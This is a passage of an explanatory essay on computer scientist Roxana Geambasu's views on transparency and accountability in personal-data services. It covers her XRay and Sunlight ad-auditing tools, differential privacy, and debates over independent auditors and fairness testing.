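# Roxana Geambasu's public views on accountability and transparency in data-driven systems

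## The problem Geambasu describes and the ideas needed to follow her

Roxana Geambasu is a computer scientist at Columbia University who has argued since about 2014 that services built on personal data escape outside scrutiny, and that engineers should build the tools to check and limit them. She took her first degree in Bucharest, in her native Romania, and her doctorate at the University of Washington in 2011. She joined Columbia that autumn and has had tenure there since 2020. Her CV gives her field as software systems with a focus on security and privacy, which means she works on operating systems, databases and the other software on which applications run. Lawyers and policy scholars often lead the debate over such services, but Geambasu approaches it as an engineer. She describes her graduate course, *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, as being about systems, unlike Columbia's other privacy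 classes, which deal with theory or law.

### The black box

Geambasu studies data-driven systems, which are services whose outputs (ads, prices, recommendations, predictions) depend on data that companies gather about people. In August 2014 Steve Lohr of the New York Times wrote about XRay, a program her group used to trace Gmail ads to the emails that had triggered them. "The web today is a big black box," she told him. "What's needed is transparency." Her old department, UW CSE, reprinted the remark in its post *Tracking the use of personal data on the web* (2014).

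To an engineer, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs one can observe but whose inner workings one cannot. The phrase is a complaint, but it also suggests a method, since anyone who controls the inputs and records the outputs can learn a good deal without opening the box. *XRay*, the research paper Geambasu co-wrote with Lécuyer, Ducoffe and others, uses the term in this technical sense. The paper concedes that its method cannot detect uses of data that never produce anything a user can see. It also mentions that Amazon and YouTube already gave users detailed explanations of their recommendations, while Gmail's explanations of its ads were not as detailed. Calling the web "a big black box" is therefore something of an overstatement. The group's project page at Columbia University, *What are "They" doing with our data?*, says more cautiously that the web "can be" one.

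Geambasu (2017) begins *Privacy in a Data-Driven World*, a set of slides for a workshop of security researchers, with a puzzle about which emails in a mailbox led to which of the ads beside it. The five emails are about a vacation, homosexuality, a pregnancy, unemployment and buying a Ford. The three ads are for Ralph Lauren clothes, a hotel, and car loans for people with credit problems. It is easy to guess that the vacation email led to the hotel ad. The car loan ad might follow from the Ford email, the unemployment email, or both. Nothing in the mailbox obviously points to Ralph Lauren, but Geambasu's worked example later in the talk ties that ad to the pregnancy email. Choosing what to show a person based on data about them is called targeting, and the person sees only the result.

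One reason Geambasu gave the New York Times for concern about even a clothes ad was that leaked targeting information allows "a very hidden kind of discrimination". ETCentric's *Transparency for the Web* also reported the remark. The XRay paper explains how the leak happens. An advertiser aims an ad at emails containing the word "gay". If a reader clicks on the ad and then logs in to buy something, the advertiser can attach the trait to a name. The reader has disclosed it unknowingly, even though the mail provider never handed over a message.

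On the 2017 slides, Geambasu asks who has what data, what they use it for, and whether those uses are good or bad for us. She then writes that users and watchdogs such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, are "equally blind". Taken literally, this is too strong, because the FTC, unlike a user, can compel a company to produce records. The XRay paper makes a narrower claim, that investigators lack robust tools for tracking data across a changing web. This is easier to defend, because legal powers help little if a regulator has no sign that a practice exists and so doesn't know which records to demand.

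In a short profile for Popular Science's *The Brilliant Ten* (2014), Geambasu said she picks projects by what "really, really annoys me" and doubted that people have anonymity "at all anymore". She also expected "services declaring what data they use" to become extremely important. Such declarations would come from the companies themselves, whereas XRay works without their help. The journalist, not Geambasu, connects the two ideas, writing that she will keep exposing how companies use data for as long as they stay silent about it.

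Remarks like these are a small part of an uneven record. Her CV lists a briefing on Capitol Hill in 2014, a talk at the FTC in 2015 with a commissioner in the audience, and dozens of seminars, but gives only their titles. She wrote her slides herself, but they are terse and sometimes old. The 2017 set still introduces her as an assistant professor, a post she had left by January 2016, and it contains two copies of the same slide, one with a paper marked as submitted and a newer one with the paper published. Some of its lines may therefore be a year or two older than the talk. The research papers are fuller and more careful, but XRay has eight authors, so "we argue" shows what she was willing to sign, which may not be how she would put it alone. Some accounts of her work are not independent of each other. The opening paragraphs of the Washington post match Columbia University's *XRay*, her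 group's own release, almost word for word. The views that can most safely be attributed to her are those she repeats across years and kinds of document, such as her complaint that nobody outside can see how services use data. A single phrase such as "equally blind" is weaker evidence of her views.

### Privacy without secrecy

Geambasu's most unusual idea appears on a project page for the early-career award (CAREER) that the US National Science Foundation gave her in 2014. She and her group write there that privacy has "all but disappeared". They set aside definitions of privacy based on confidentiality and secrecy, which they no longer believe attainable, and say they want to promote a "responsible, fair, and accountable" approach to managing people's data. Accountability means assigning responsibility for what a system does and making someone correct it, and transparency is a means to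 that end. The page is undated, but it calls her an assistant professor, which suggests 2014 or 2015.

An example shows how this differs from two more familiar ideas, privacy as secrecy and privacy as personal control. Suppose a man emails a friend about his illness. He has agreed to terms that let his mail provider's software read his messages to choose ads, and let advertisers use whatever they learn from his clicks. One ad leads to a support group. Another leads to an insurer that charges more to anyone who arrives through it, without telling them (the XRay paper describes a hypothetical FTC investigator who suspects this practice). Both ads are wrong if privacy means secrecy, because the software should never have read the email, but acceptable if it means control, because he agreed to the terms and can withdraw. Under Geambasu's definition, the support group ad is probably fine but the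 insurer's surcharge is not, regardless of what he agreed to. Another problem is that neither he nor a regulator can find out about the surcharge.

Geambasu had earlier seen the problem differently, as a loss of control. In her dissertation, *Regaining Control over Cloud and Mobile Data*, Geambasu (2011) notes that someone who uploads a photo to Facebook cannot ensure that the company deletes it when asked. Her remedies gave control back to users. One of them, Vanish, encrypts a message and scatters pieces of the key across many computers, which erase them after a set time, so that every copy becomes unreadable whether or not the service cooperates. Three years later, the XRay paper lists Vanish among existing protection tools and explains why they fall short. A user who encrypts all her email can no longer search it, and if she encrypts only the sensitive messages, she will miss some. The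 XRay group write that if protection is too cumbersome or too harmful to business, people should at least be able to know who is handling their data and for what purpose.

This argument from convenience supports a weaker claim than the one on the project page. It shows that people who want a service to work on their data cannot easily keep the data from that service, but not that secrecy is unattainable in general. End-to-end encrypted messaging, which billions of people now use, is a fair counterexample for the content of messages, though it does not hide the searches and purchases that a company needs to see to respond to them.

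The replacement is also less novel than the project page suggests. In her course, Geambasu teaches the Fair Information Practices, a decades-old list of principles for handling personal data that already includes openness, accountability and limits on use. She tells her students that big data and machine learning encourage departures from these principles. Her work is distinctive because she builds systems and took up the part of the list that engineers usually leave to lawyers. The project page proposes that the FTC and consumer organisations check whether web applications treat people "responsibly and fairly", but it gives no standard for deciding this.

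### Tools for outsiders, tools for developers

Geambasu sorts her research under two headings on the 2017 slides. One is transparency tools, software that shows outsiders which data a service uses and for what outputs. It includes XRay, its successor Sunlight, and Pebbles, which shows how mobile apps manage the data they store. The other heading covers tools and "development abstractions", ready-made components for programmers who want to build applications that protect privacy. It includes CleanOS, a mobile operating system; FairTest, a toolkit developers use to look for discriminatory effects; and Pyramid, which limits how much of its stored data a company exposes.

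The first kind of tool is for people who have no access to a service and some reason to distrust it, and the second is for well-meaning developers with full access. Each is weak alone, because a company can decline to use a developer's tool, and an outsider who finds a fault cannot repair it. Deterrence connects the two. *Roxana Geambasu*, her Columbia Engineering faculty profile, gives the purpose of oversight as to "detect and deter" unfair and deceptive practices. If companies expect outsiders to catch them, they have a reason to want the developers' tools. Whether they expect this depends on regulators and markets, not on software.

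Both halves go back to her first years at Columbia. Tang, Ames and colleagues (2012), in *CleanOS*, altered the Android system so that a phone tracks sensitive data in its memory and storage, encrypts it, and moves the key to the cloud once the data has gone unused for a set period. A thief who takes the phone can then read little of the data. Geambasu had sketched such a system in the closing pages of her dissertation. XRay followed in 2014. The two projects fit together less neatly than the slide implies. CleanOS protects people from thieves with the help of cloud services that its designers assume to be trustworthy, whereas XRay was built on doubt about what such services do. The developers' half of the programme thus began as an older kind of secrecy project and turned to companies' own use of data later, as machine learning spread. Geambasu told Elliott (2019), in *Keeping Sensitive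 Data Private*, that artificial intelligence and similar technologies are "extremely data hungry". By then her main tool was differential privacy.

### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

A model or a statistic can reveal information about the people whose data went into it. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019), which Geambasu co-wrote, cites language models that had absorbed credit card and social security numbers from users' emails. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation releases.

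Geambasu, in her lecture in *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, works through several definitions of privacy that fail. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that the results of an analysis should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without those results. No useful analysis can meet this demand, because learning about a population means learning about its members. Geambasu weakens the requirement in steps until she reaches this one: the results should not let anyone learn anything new, with confidence, about a person in the data that they would not have learned had that person been left out. Differential privacy defines "new" and "with confidence" exactly.

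Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single entry. Let Q be a computation that includes some randomness, and let S be any set of results it might produce. Q is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

P[Q(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[Q(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one entry can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. An entry may be a single click or everything one person ever did, and counting everything a person did as one entry protects people far better. Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.72. Geambasu gives the example of a company whose terms ask users to let it compute statistics with ε limited to 0.1. Agreeing raises anyone's risk by at most 11 percent of what it was, so a low risk stays low.

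The same numbers limit an adversary who studies the output to learn whether a particular person was in the data. Leaving δ aside, if he tolerates false alarms 5 percent of the time, he can recognise a real participant at most about 5.5 percent of the time at ε = 0.1, and at most 13.6 percent at ε = 1. Geambasu's rule of thumb is 0.1 for simple statistics, but she says that machine learning needs 1 or even 10. At 10 the factor exceeds 22,000, and the inequality alone rules out very little. She warns students that the reassuring interpretations assume a low ε.

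The allowance δ (delta) is roughly the probability that the limit on ε fails, so it has to be tiny. In a database of n people, she calls 1/n dangerous and 1/n² generally acceptable. With a million people, for example, a program that published each person's full record with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition at δ = 1/n, but it would expose one person on average every time it ran.

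To meet the definition, programmers add random noise to the answer. The amount of noise is proportional to the most that one entry could change the answer, and inversely proportional to ε. One person changes a count of brown-eyed people by at most one. At ε = 0.1, with the standard noise for such a count, half of all answers land within about seven of the truth. An error of seven makes a count of ten people useless but hardly matters in a count of a thousand, so the method favours those who hold a lot of data.

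Differential privacy does not stop anyone from drawing conclusions about a person. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung cancer, an insurer who knows that X smokes can infer that X is at higher risk, whether or not X took part in the study. Geambasu uses almost the same example to show what the definition does not cover. It also does not cover most of what her project page asked for, since a company could keep to a strict limit on ε and still treat the smoker unfairly.

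Privacy losses add up, and this is the property that matters most for running a real service. If one computation is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and a second one on the same data is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of at most 1, and the factor for all of them together is at most 2.72. (For a long series, tighter formulas let the loss grow with the square root of the number of releases.) Whoever holds the data can fix a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and count every release against it. With a budget of 1, an eleventh release at 0.1 would exceed the limit, so the holder has to refuse it or find data that no release has used yet.

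## Transparency tools that test a service from outside

A privacy budget protects people only if the company that holds their data agrees to follow it. Geambasu's transparency tools work without the company's agreement because they treat the service as a black box and run experiments on it. Her case for these tools, pieced together from her talks and papers, is that services use personal data in ways outsiders cannot see, that controlled experiments can reveal those uses without the company's help, and that services will behave better if they expect outsiders to discover what they are doing.

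She made this argument on 14 January 2016 at PrivacyCon, the FTC's research conference on privacy. According to the FTC transcript (2016), she opened by asking the audience to solve the mailbox puzzle from her slides. The first guess, that the Ralph Lauren ad targeted the vacation email, was wrong. Someone correctly guessed that the hotel ad targeted the email about homosexuality rather than the vacation one. Geambasu then said that "obscurity and lack of oversight can lead to abuses, either intentional or not". She said tools like hers would let the FTC audit web services and "keep them accountable for their actions".

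### How much is hidden

"Everything is obscure on the web," she told the same audience. Her group's own measurements are more mixed. *Sunlight* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015), a paper she co-wrote, found that half of the targeted ads in Gmail appeared beside some other email at least 48 percent of the time. Only about 28 percent always appeared beside the email they targeted. On ordinary websites, 73 percent of targeted ads appeared only on the site they targeted. Some of this targeting is easy to recognize without software, such as an ad for a rehab clinic on a site about recovering from addiction.

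In Columbia's release *New tool expands tracking of personal data on the Web* (2015), the group suggests that data now flows in such complex ways that companies themselves may not know how targeting happens. Anupam Datta of Carnegie Mellon University, who led work on a similar tool called AdFisher, made much the same point in MIT Technology Review's *Probing the Dark Side of Google’s Ad-Targeting System* (2015). If they are right, the declarations by services that Geambasu hoped for in 2014 would not be enough. Companies cannot declare targeting they don't know about, though experiments can still detect it.

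### XRay and its shadow accounts

XRay compares accounts that differ in known ways. Geambasu explains the idea on her slides with the Ralph Lauren ad and three of the emails, about a vacation (E1), homosexuality (E2) and pregnancy (E3). Alongside the main account, the experimenter creates three shadow accounts, test accounts that each hold only part of the user's data. The experimenter puts a different pair of emails in each, reloads the pages and records where the ad appears.

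| Account | Emails in it | Does the ad appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Main account | E1, E2, E3 | Yes |
| Shadow account 1 | E1, E2 | No |
| Shadow account 2 | E1, E3 | Yes |
| Shadow account 3 | E2, E3 | Yes |

The ad appears in every account that contains E3 and in no others, which suggests that it targets E3, but three accounts are weak evidence. If Gmail showed the ad at random, with a 50% chance in each shadow account, the ad would appear in exactly two of the three accounts three times out of eight, and each time it would seem to target one of the emails.

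Real services are also noisy, and Gmail often fails to show a targeted ad to an account that qualifies for it. Lécuyer and colleagues therefore built XRay to score each email by how probable the observed pattern of accounts seeing the ad would be if that email were the target. This probability depends on how often accounts with the target email see the ad and how often accounts without it do, and XRay estimates both rates from the data. It also scores the possibility that the ad has no target. A separate score reflects how often the ad appears directly beside each email, and XRay averages the two scores.

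The main obstacle was the number of accounts, which would have to double with each added email to cover every combination. The group proved that if an ad depends on only a few emails, the number of accounts need grow only with the logarithm of the number of emails. If each account gets a random half of the emails, each account that shows the ad rules out about half of the remaining possible triggers, because it doesn't contain them. Doubling the number of emails therefore requires only about one more such account. In the Gmail tests, going from 2 emails to 51 raised the number of accounts needed from 8 to 21.

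The group reports that XRay achieved precision and recall of 80 to 90 percent on Gmail, YouTube and Amazon. Precision is the share of reported links that are correct, and recall is the share of real links that the tool finds. The YouTube and Amazon figures are more reliable because the group could check XRay against the services' own explanations. For Gmail, people (mostly project members) judged by eye which email each ad had probably targeted. A smaller test is more convincing because the researchers knew the correct answers, although its rare keywords made it easy. They bought four Google ad campaigns aimed at the keywords Chaldean poetry, steampunk, cosplay and falconry, and XRay traced all four ads to the right emails.

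The XRay paper describes several hypothetical users. Ann, an ordinary Gmail user, wants to know what an ad targets before she clicks on it. Bob, an FTC investigator, is looking for evidence against an insurer. Carla, a journalist, notices that Google has deleted a sentence about school accounts from its privacy policy and checks whether emails in those accounts now affect ads elsewhere. The later Sunlight project was no longer aimed at ordinary users like Ann. Columbia's 2015 release names regulators, consumer watchdogs and journalists as the audience, and the Sunlight paper assumes users with the skill to collect their own data. This makes sense, since few people would maintain a couple of dozen shadow accounts to find out what a clothes ad targets.

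### Sunlight and the problem of coincidence

XRay's findings are usually right, but the tool gives Bob no way to know which ones to trust, and he must interview advertisers and demand records based on a single finding. Sunlight attaches a measure of confidence to each finding.

The auditor first decides at random, independently for each email and account, whether to place that email in that account. XRay also used random placement but kept similar emails together. With independent placement, if accounts that hold the pregnancy email see an ad more often, the auditor can say that the email caused the difference, because nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. She then splits the accounts into a training set and a test set. On the training set, Sunlight uses sparse regression, a statistical method that explains each ad with as few emails as possible and again keeps the number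 of accounts logarithmic. The result is a hypothesis that the ad targets a single email, such as the pregnancy email, or at least one of a short list of emails.

Sunlight then tests the hypothesis on the test set, which played no part in forming it. Let α be the probability of placing the email in any one account, N the number of test accounts that saw the ad, and B the number of those that also hold the email. The p-value is the probability of getting B or more by luck if the ad has nothing to do with the email:

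p = Σ (from i = B to N) C(N, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(N − i)

A low p-value is not enough when an auditor tests many hypotheses. Suppose α is one half and an ad appears in ten test accounts, all of which hold the email. The p-value is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, but an auditor who tests 1,000 such hypotheses should expect about one result this strong by luck alone. She can apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5 percent. The strongest of the 1,000 results must then have a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Meeting that threshold would take fifteen appearances, all in accounts that hold the email, for a p-value of 1 in 32,768.

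Sunlight uses a different correction by default, Benjamini-Yekutieli, which allows some false findings as long as they make up no more than 5 percent of all findings on average. It is stricter than Holm-Bonferroni for a lone finding, which in this example would need eighteen appearances, but it becomes more lenient as findings accumulate. If a hundred of the 1,000 hypotheses each rested on eleven appearances, all hundred would pass, whereas Holm-Bonferroni would reject them all.

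Appearances are counted by account, so an ad that one account sees 500 times counts once. In its Gmail study, the group set α at 0.2, which makes coincidences rarer. At that value, seven appearances would have passed the Holm-Bonferroni test in the example.

Because of this caution, Sunlight misses more real links than XRay does. When the group ran Sunlight on XRay's old data, Sunlight found only 46 percent of the real links on Amazon and 52 percent on YouTube, while XRay found 78 and 68 percent. Every link Sunlight reported was correct, compared with 81 and 93 percent of XRay's.

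AdFisher, also from 2015, is equally rigorous but tests narrower questions. Its co-author Michael Tschantz described it at PrivacyCon just before Geambasu spoke. The program opens fresh browsers and assigns them at random to two groups that differ in one respect. In the best-known experiment, half the browsers were identified to Google as male and half as female. All then visited job sites, and the program compared the ads they received on a news site. Google had shown ads for a career coaching service almost only to the "male" browsers, though who was responsible is still disputed. AdFisher suits an auditor who already has one suspicion to check, whereas Sunlight can search hundreds of inputs at once. But Sunlight has to assume that what one account is shown does not depend on what the others are shown. The XRay paper gives a reason to doubt this, since advertisers set daily budgets and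 an ad can disappear from every account when the money runs out. AdFisher's test does not need this assumption, but it requires far more computing and is less likely to detect a weak effect.

### The Gmail study

For 33 days in October and November 2014, Geambasu's group used Sunlight's method on Gmail. The researchers wrote just over 300 emails, each containing a keyword or short phrase on a single topic, and spread them over 119 accounts, with each email in about 24 accounts. They recorded nearly 25 million displays of 19,543 different ads. Sunlight classified 2,890, or 15 percent, as targeted. The true share may well be higher, because if only ten accounts saw an ad, about three of them would be in the test set, too few for the result to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

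Some of the links contradicted a Google help page that promised not to target ads on "race, religion, sexual orientation, health, or sensitive financial categories". According to Columbia's 2015 release, the word "unemployed" in a subject line brought up ads for easy car loans, "depressed" brought up an ad for a service that finds cheating spouses, and "Jewish" brought up an ad for a free ancestor search.

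Geambasu put this more strongly in her PrivacyCon talk than in the paper. She told the audience that the group had found "a lot of examples" and that they covered every topic on Google's list. In the paper, Lécuyer and colleagues write that the ads appear to contradict an "official-looking" help page, but they call the violations "needles in a haystack" and add that several topics, including fatal diseases, attracted no targeted ads. Both accounts can be true of 20,000 ads, but the talk would have left a worse impression of Gmail than the paper.

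She also told the FTC that Sunlight's precision was about 95 percent. The group had inspected 100 high-confidence links from the Gmail and web experiments and counted any link they could not explain as an error, which gave 95 percent for Gmail and 96 percent for the web. This check measures how believable the links are, and Geambasu's slides acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. It can also count real links as errors. One "error" was a luggage company's ad tied to an email about ordering cheap drugs online. The ad appeared 437 times in at least 15 accounts, almost always beside that email, so the link was probably real. A less subjective test was to predict which accounts would show an ad. With the default correction, the best predictions for Gmail were right about 90 percent of the time.

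It is less clear what the ads contradict. In the XRay experiments, an email about divorce attracted ads for wedding ceremonies, apparently because it contained the word "marriage". If Gmail matched ads to words without regard to context, the ad for the ancestor search may have been matched to the word "Jewish" without anyone choosing religion as a target. Google could then truthfully say that it had no such category, but a person who clicked the ad would still have revealed the same thing to the advertiser.

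Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the Gmail study, but it did respond to similar tests. When MIT Technology Review asked about AdFisher, a spokeswoman said that advertisers can choose their audience and that Google has policies on which interest-based ads it allows. Google was harsher about an earlier Gmail test, in which a man named Newman sent the same email about an arrest from accounts named Connor Erickson and DeShawn Washington and compared the lawyers' ads. A Google representative told the news site Colorlines that this was "flawed methodology" and that Google did not select ads based on sensitive information. The criticism of the method is fair for a comparison of that kind, but hard to make against 119 randomised accounts. Sunlight cannot confirm or refute Google's claim about how its system selects ads.

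### What the experiments miss

Geambasu acknowledges this last limit in her slides, which state that Sunlight cannot explain which company is responsible for the targeting, or whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Columbia University's page of XRay examples describes the results as "quantified hints" that could justify a full investigation. One example is ads for car loans with no credit checks, which followed words such as "debt" and "loan". The page says that XRay cannot confirm whether lenders were deliberately targeting people in debt.

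She has been less consistent about how much the tools miss. At PrivacyCon she credited Sunlight with "reasonable recall", but in her 2017 slides she called recall "impossible to quantify manually", because nobody could look through thousands of ads and hundreds of emails for links the program had overlooked. Recall was measured directly only on Amazon and YouTube, where Sunlight found about half the links. An auditor can therefore take a positive finding seriously, but a negative one is almost no evidence of a company's good conduct.

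In mid-2015 Geambasu told MIT Technology Review that the results from XRay and AdFisher were "still only suggestive", that the examples "could be rare exceptions", and that researchers needed to study these systems "at much larger scale". But more ads produce more hypotheses, and the statistical correction for testing many hypotheses at once then becomes stricter. In the group's smaller web experiment, 88 percent of hypotheses had p-values below 0.05 before correction and 74 percent after the default correction. In the larger experiment, with four times as many ads, the share fell from 75 to 46 percent. Some of the rejected hypotheses were surely true. The group proposed a future version of Sunlight that would run extra experiments on the most plausible hypotheses.

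The accounts belonged to invented people whose mail consisted of keywords, so the 15 percent figure is weak evidence about real inboxes. The tools also rely on the service not trying to defeat them. A company could look for accounts that share many emails and constantly reload pages, then disable them or show them harmless ads.

### Whether exposure changes behaviour

The claim that exposure makes services behave better has the least evidence behind it. XRay became public in August 2014, and on 10 November Google abruptly shut down the Gmail ads that the group was studying. But Google's *Native Gmail ads arrive in AdWords* (2015) reports that the company was selling Gmail ads in a new format the next year, and in 2016 Google relaxed several of its rules on what such ads could promote. Greene (2017), in *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise*, announced that Google would stop scanning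 consumer Gmail to personalise ads. Greene headed Google's cloud business, and SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that her division had pushed for the change because business customers were confusing their own ad-free Gmail with the free version. Years of bad publicity may have contributed to that confusion, but no evidence links the decision to an outside test.

Exposing a service's practices has worked better when someone with legal power was involved. In a real case similar to Carla's story about school accounts, court documents revealed in early 2014 that Google could have used students' emails to target ads in their personal accounts. Within months, Google promised to stop. Associated Press' *Google to shield students from digital ads* (2014) reported that more than 30 million people used the education service. In Canada, a man complained that he kept seeing ads for sleep apnea devices across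 the web after searching for them. The privacy regulator investigated, and Google then took steps that satisfied it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Use of sensitive health information for targeting of Google ads* (2014). Neither case required a tool like XRay, but both fit Geambasu's view that a finding should start an investigation, and they suggest that publicity alone is weak pressure.

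AdFisher's results had a more ambiguous effect. The program had shown that Google's ad settings page did not reveal everything that influenced a person's ads. Some months after contacting Google, the researchers noticed a new disclaimer on the page that the settings controlled only "some of the Google ads that you see". If the research prompted this, it led Google to describe the settings more accurately but not to change the targeting.

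### Outside testing today

Google now says it does not use Gmail content for ads at all, and its *Ads that respect your privacy* makes the same promise about files and photos. Jared Newman's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*, in Fast Company Middle East, describes a new feature that lets users in 2026 have Google's AI consult their email when it answers a question. The answer becomes part of their search history, which Google does use for ads. A spokesperson told Newman that Google was not using Gmail data for targeted ads "right now". An auditor could test that statement with shadow accounts by randomly assigning emails to them, asking the AI the same questions from each, and checking whether the ads shown elsewhere differed.

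Researchers were still running such experiments in 2025, mostly on video and social media feeds, and now usually call the accounts sock puppets. The law has become somewhat more permissive of their use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal judge held that academics who planned to test job sites with fake profiles would not commit a crime under the federal computer fraud law merely by breaking the sites' terms of service. The ruling does not prevent companies from closing the accounts. In the European Union, the largest platforms have since 2023 had to publish searchable archives of their ads, along with the main targeting criteria advertisers used. These archives record what the advertiser asked for, so they would not have linked the Ralph Lauren ad to a pregnancy if the platform's own algorithm had made the connection.

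## Independent auditors, developer testing and who is responsible

An outside experiment can prove that a service used certain data and still not identify who is responsible. This happened with the career coaching ad that Google showed almost only to "male" browsers.

### Five explanations for one ad

Datta listed the possible culprits in his talk, according to the transcript of the FTC's *PrivacyCon* (2016). Google's programmers might have built the system to discriminate, which he thought highly unlikely but could not rule out. The advertiser, the Barrett Group, might have asked Google to favour men, or it might have asked for high earners and Google's software might have treated being male as a sign of a high income. (The firm told journalists it was targeting people over 45 who earned more than $100,000.) Other advertisers might have outbid it for women, leaving it with the men. Or men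 might have clicked on the ad more often, and software that learns from clicks might then have shown it to more men.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If the Barrett Group targeted men, someone can tell it to stop, but if other advertisers outbid it, nobody chose to exclude women, and only Google can change how its auction works. Datta said researchers could not tell from outside which explanation was right, and he asked technology companies to let them see the internals of their systems. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor on the panel that followed, thought people expected too much from access to an algorithm, "as though, if they can look at it, they're going to understand it". She thought inspectors would also need statistical tools.

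Outsiders can also test an ad system by buying ads themselves. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported in 2019 on a gender-neutral Facebook ad they had run for careers in science and technology. Fewer women than men saw it, although women who saw it were more likely to click. This was probably because advertisers pay more to reach young women. The result makes the outbidding explanation more plausible for the coaching ad, but it cannot show what happened inside Google.

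In the panel discussion, Geambasu talked more about evidence than about blame. She called reliance on invented accounts "the biggest problem in web transparency work today". Such accounts may miss targeting that real people see, or attract targeting that no real person would, and she wanted tools that use real users' data. James Cooper of George Mason University's law school asked what harm the coaching ad had done, given that perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks on an ad. Datta conceded that a single ad was not enough to change public policy and that regulators would have to establish harm. Geambasu agreed "completely", saying that researchers had "a bunch of examples" but knew too little to have an impact in law. Her assessment is a better guide to what the tools could do in 2016 than her stated aim, earlier in her talk, of helping the FTC keep services accountable.

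The moderator suggested that a well-meaning company could use FairTest, her group's toolkit for developers, while AdFisher and Sunlight caught the others. "That's exactly the way we're thinking," Geambasu replied. She explained that developers would need help "when the pressure is on from the exterior". This is her clearest statement of how the two halves of her research fit together. The arrangement works best when one company controls the whole process, because it is then clear whom to press.

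### Who would do the auditing

Geambasu's fullest statement on auditors comes from a 2015 workshop for the US intelligence agencies. The published record, the National Academies' *Privacy Research and Best Practices* (2016), is a rapporteur's paraphrase, so the wording may not be hers. She thought auditors would be valuable for overseeing data practices that users cannot see. Carl Gunter, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, asked who these auditors might be, since choosing a company or the government would raise problems of trust and conflicts of interest. Geambasu answered that finance has an established, though perhaps imperfect, infrastructure, and that something similar could be set up for the web.

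But finance relies on the two candidates Gunter distrusted. Accounting firms are companies paid by the clients they audit, and bank examiners work for the government. A partial reply to Gunter is that people can rely on an auditor with a conflict of interest if the law limits the conflict. Such laws often follow a disaster. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned more in 2000 from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors.

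Government examiners depend on their superiors rather than on a client's goodwill. In 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap new policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Giving auditors access to a web company's records is easier than giving them a standard to check those records against. A law can compel a web company to open its records just as it compels a bank. But an accountant checks a company's books against detailed accounting rules, and the United States had no general privacy law in 2015. An auditor of the web would have had little to check against beyond a few specialised statutes and each company's own promises. These would be enough to question Gmail ads that seemed to contradict Google's help page, but might not be enough to stop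 an insurer from quietly charging more to people who arrive through an ad about illness, if the insurer had never promised not to. Geambasu's proposal needs rules on fair use of data, and the workshop summary does not record her suggesting any.

### Legalising the exchange of data

At the same workshop, Geambasu described how trackers exchange information about people across websites, whether or not they know those people's names. She said researchers could do little more than try to break open the black box. One solution, which the rapporteur calls "possibly controversial", would be to make this exchange explicitly legal and then build infrastructure to ensure that companies comply with appropriate controls. The summary does not specify which controls she had in mind.

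The idea has some appeal for an auditor, who could read a log of exchanges instead of inferring them from shadow accounts. Another participant had complained that restrictions on use depend on underfunded agencies and usually come after the damage is done. The scheme would help with both problems, because software could refuse a forbidden exchange before it happened. But much of this exchange was already lawful in the United States, so companies would gain little by joining. The scheme would probably need a ban on exchanging data outside the infrastructure, which is a much bigger political demand than legalisation.

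Steven Bellovin, a Columbia colleague on the panel, mentioned a further difficulty while discussing a report by the president's science advisers, not in reply to Geambasu. The report emphasised controls on how companies use data over limits on collecting it, and some privacy advocates disliked this because even the best controls can be changed later. Their worry applies fully to her proposal. Once data has spread among many companies, a regulator who loosens the rules can make all of it available for new uses, and tightening the rules again will not undo what the companies have already learned.

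Bellovin preferred not to collect unnecessary data, since nobody can abuse data that does not exist. Geambasu agreed, but pointed out that some companies keep data in case it becomes useful. She suggested that they could at least store it separately and require permission "all the way up the management chain" before anyone opens it. This would stop a curious employee, but not managers who had decided to use the data.

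### Unfair effects as bugs

Geambasu writes on her 2017 slides that unintended discrimination is a bug, and that developers should test for it as they do for faults in functionality, performance and reliability. Her co-author Daniel Hsu made the same argument at PrivacyCon. One of their examples is the office supplier Staples, which gave online discounts to customers who lived near a rival's store. Poorer customers tended to live farther from such stores, so they tended to pay more.

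Calling this a bug lets a company fix it without admitting malice. At PrivacyCon, Cooper objected that the pricing was "completely intended", because shops charge less where they face competition. Mulligan answered that Staples had not intended to disadvantage the poor. Both were right, but a bug is something the developer didn't want. If a company learns that poor people tend to pay more under its pricing and decides to keep it, the word is no longer useful and more testing won't help.

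*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015), a paper Geambasu co-wrote, describes how a developer can look for such effects. The developer supplies data about users, along with the price, label or prediction each received. They also name the protected attributes to check, such as race or income, and the contextual attributes that define subgroups, such as state or occupation. They can also name explanatory attributes, such as a job applicant's qualifications, on which they consider it acceptable to treat people differently.

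FairTest searches part of the data for subgroups in which the protected attribute is strongly associated with the output. It tries splitting the users by each contextual attribute, keeps the split that gives the strongest average association, and repeats the process within each new group. It stops when the groups become too small or no split strengthens the association. One of its measures of association is mutual information:

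MI = Σ P(o, s) × ln[P(o, s) / (P(o) × P(s))]

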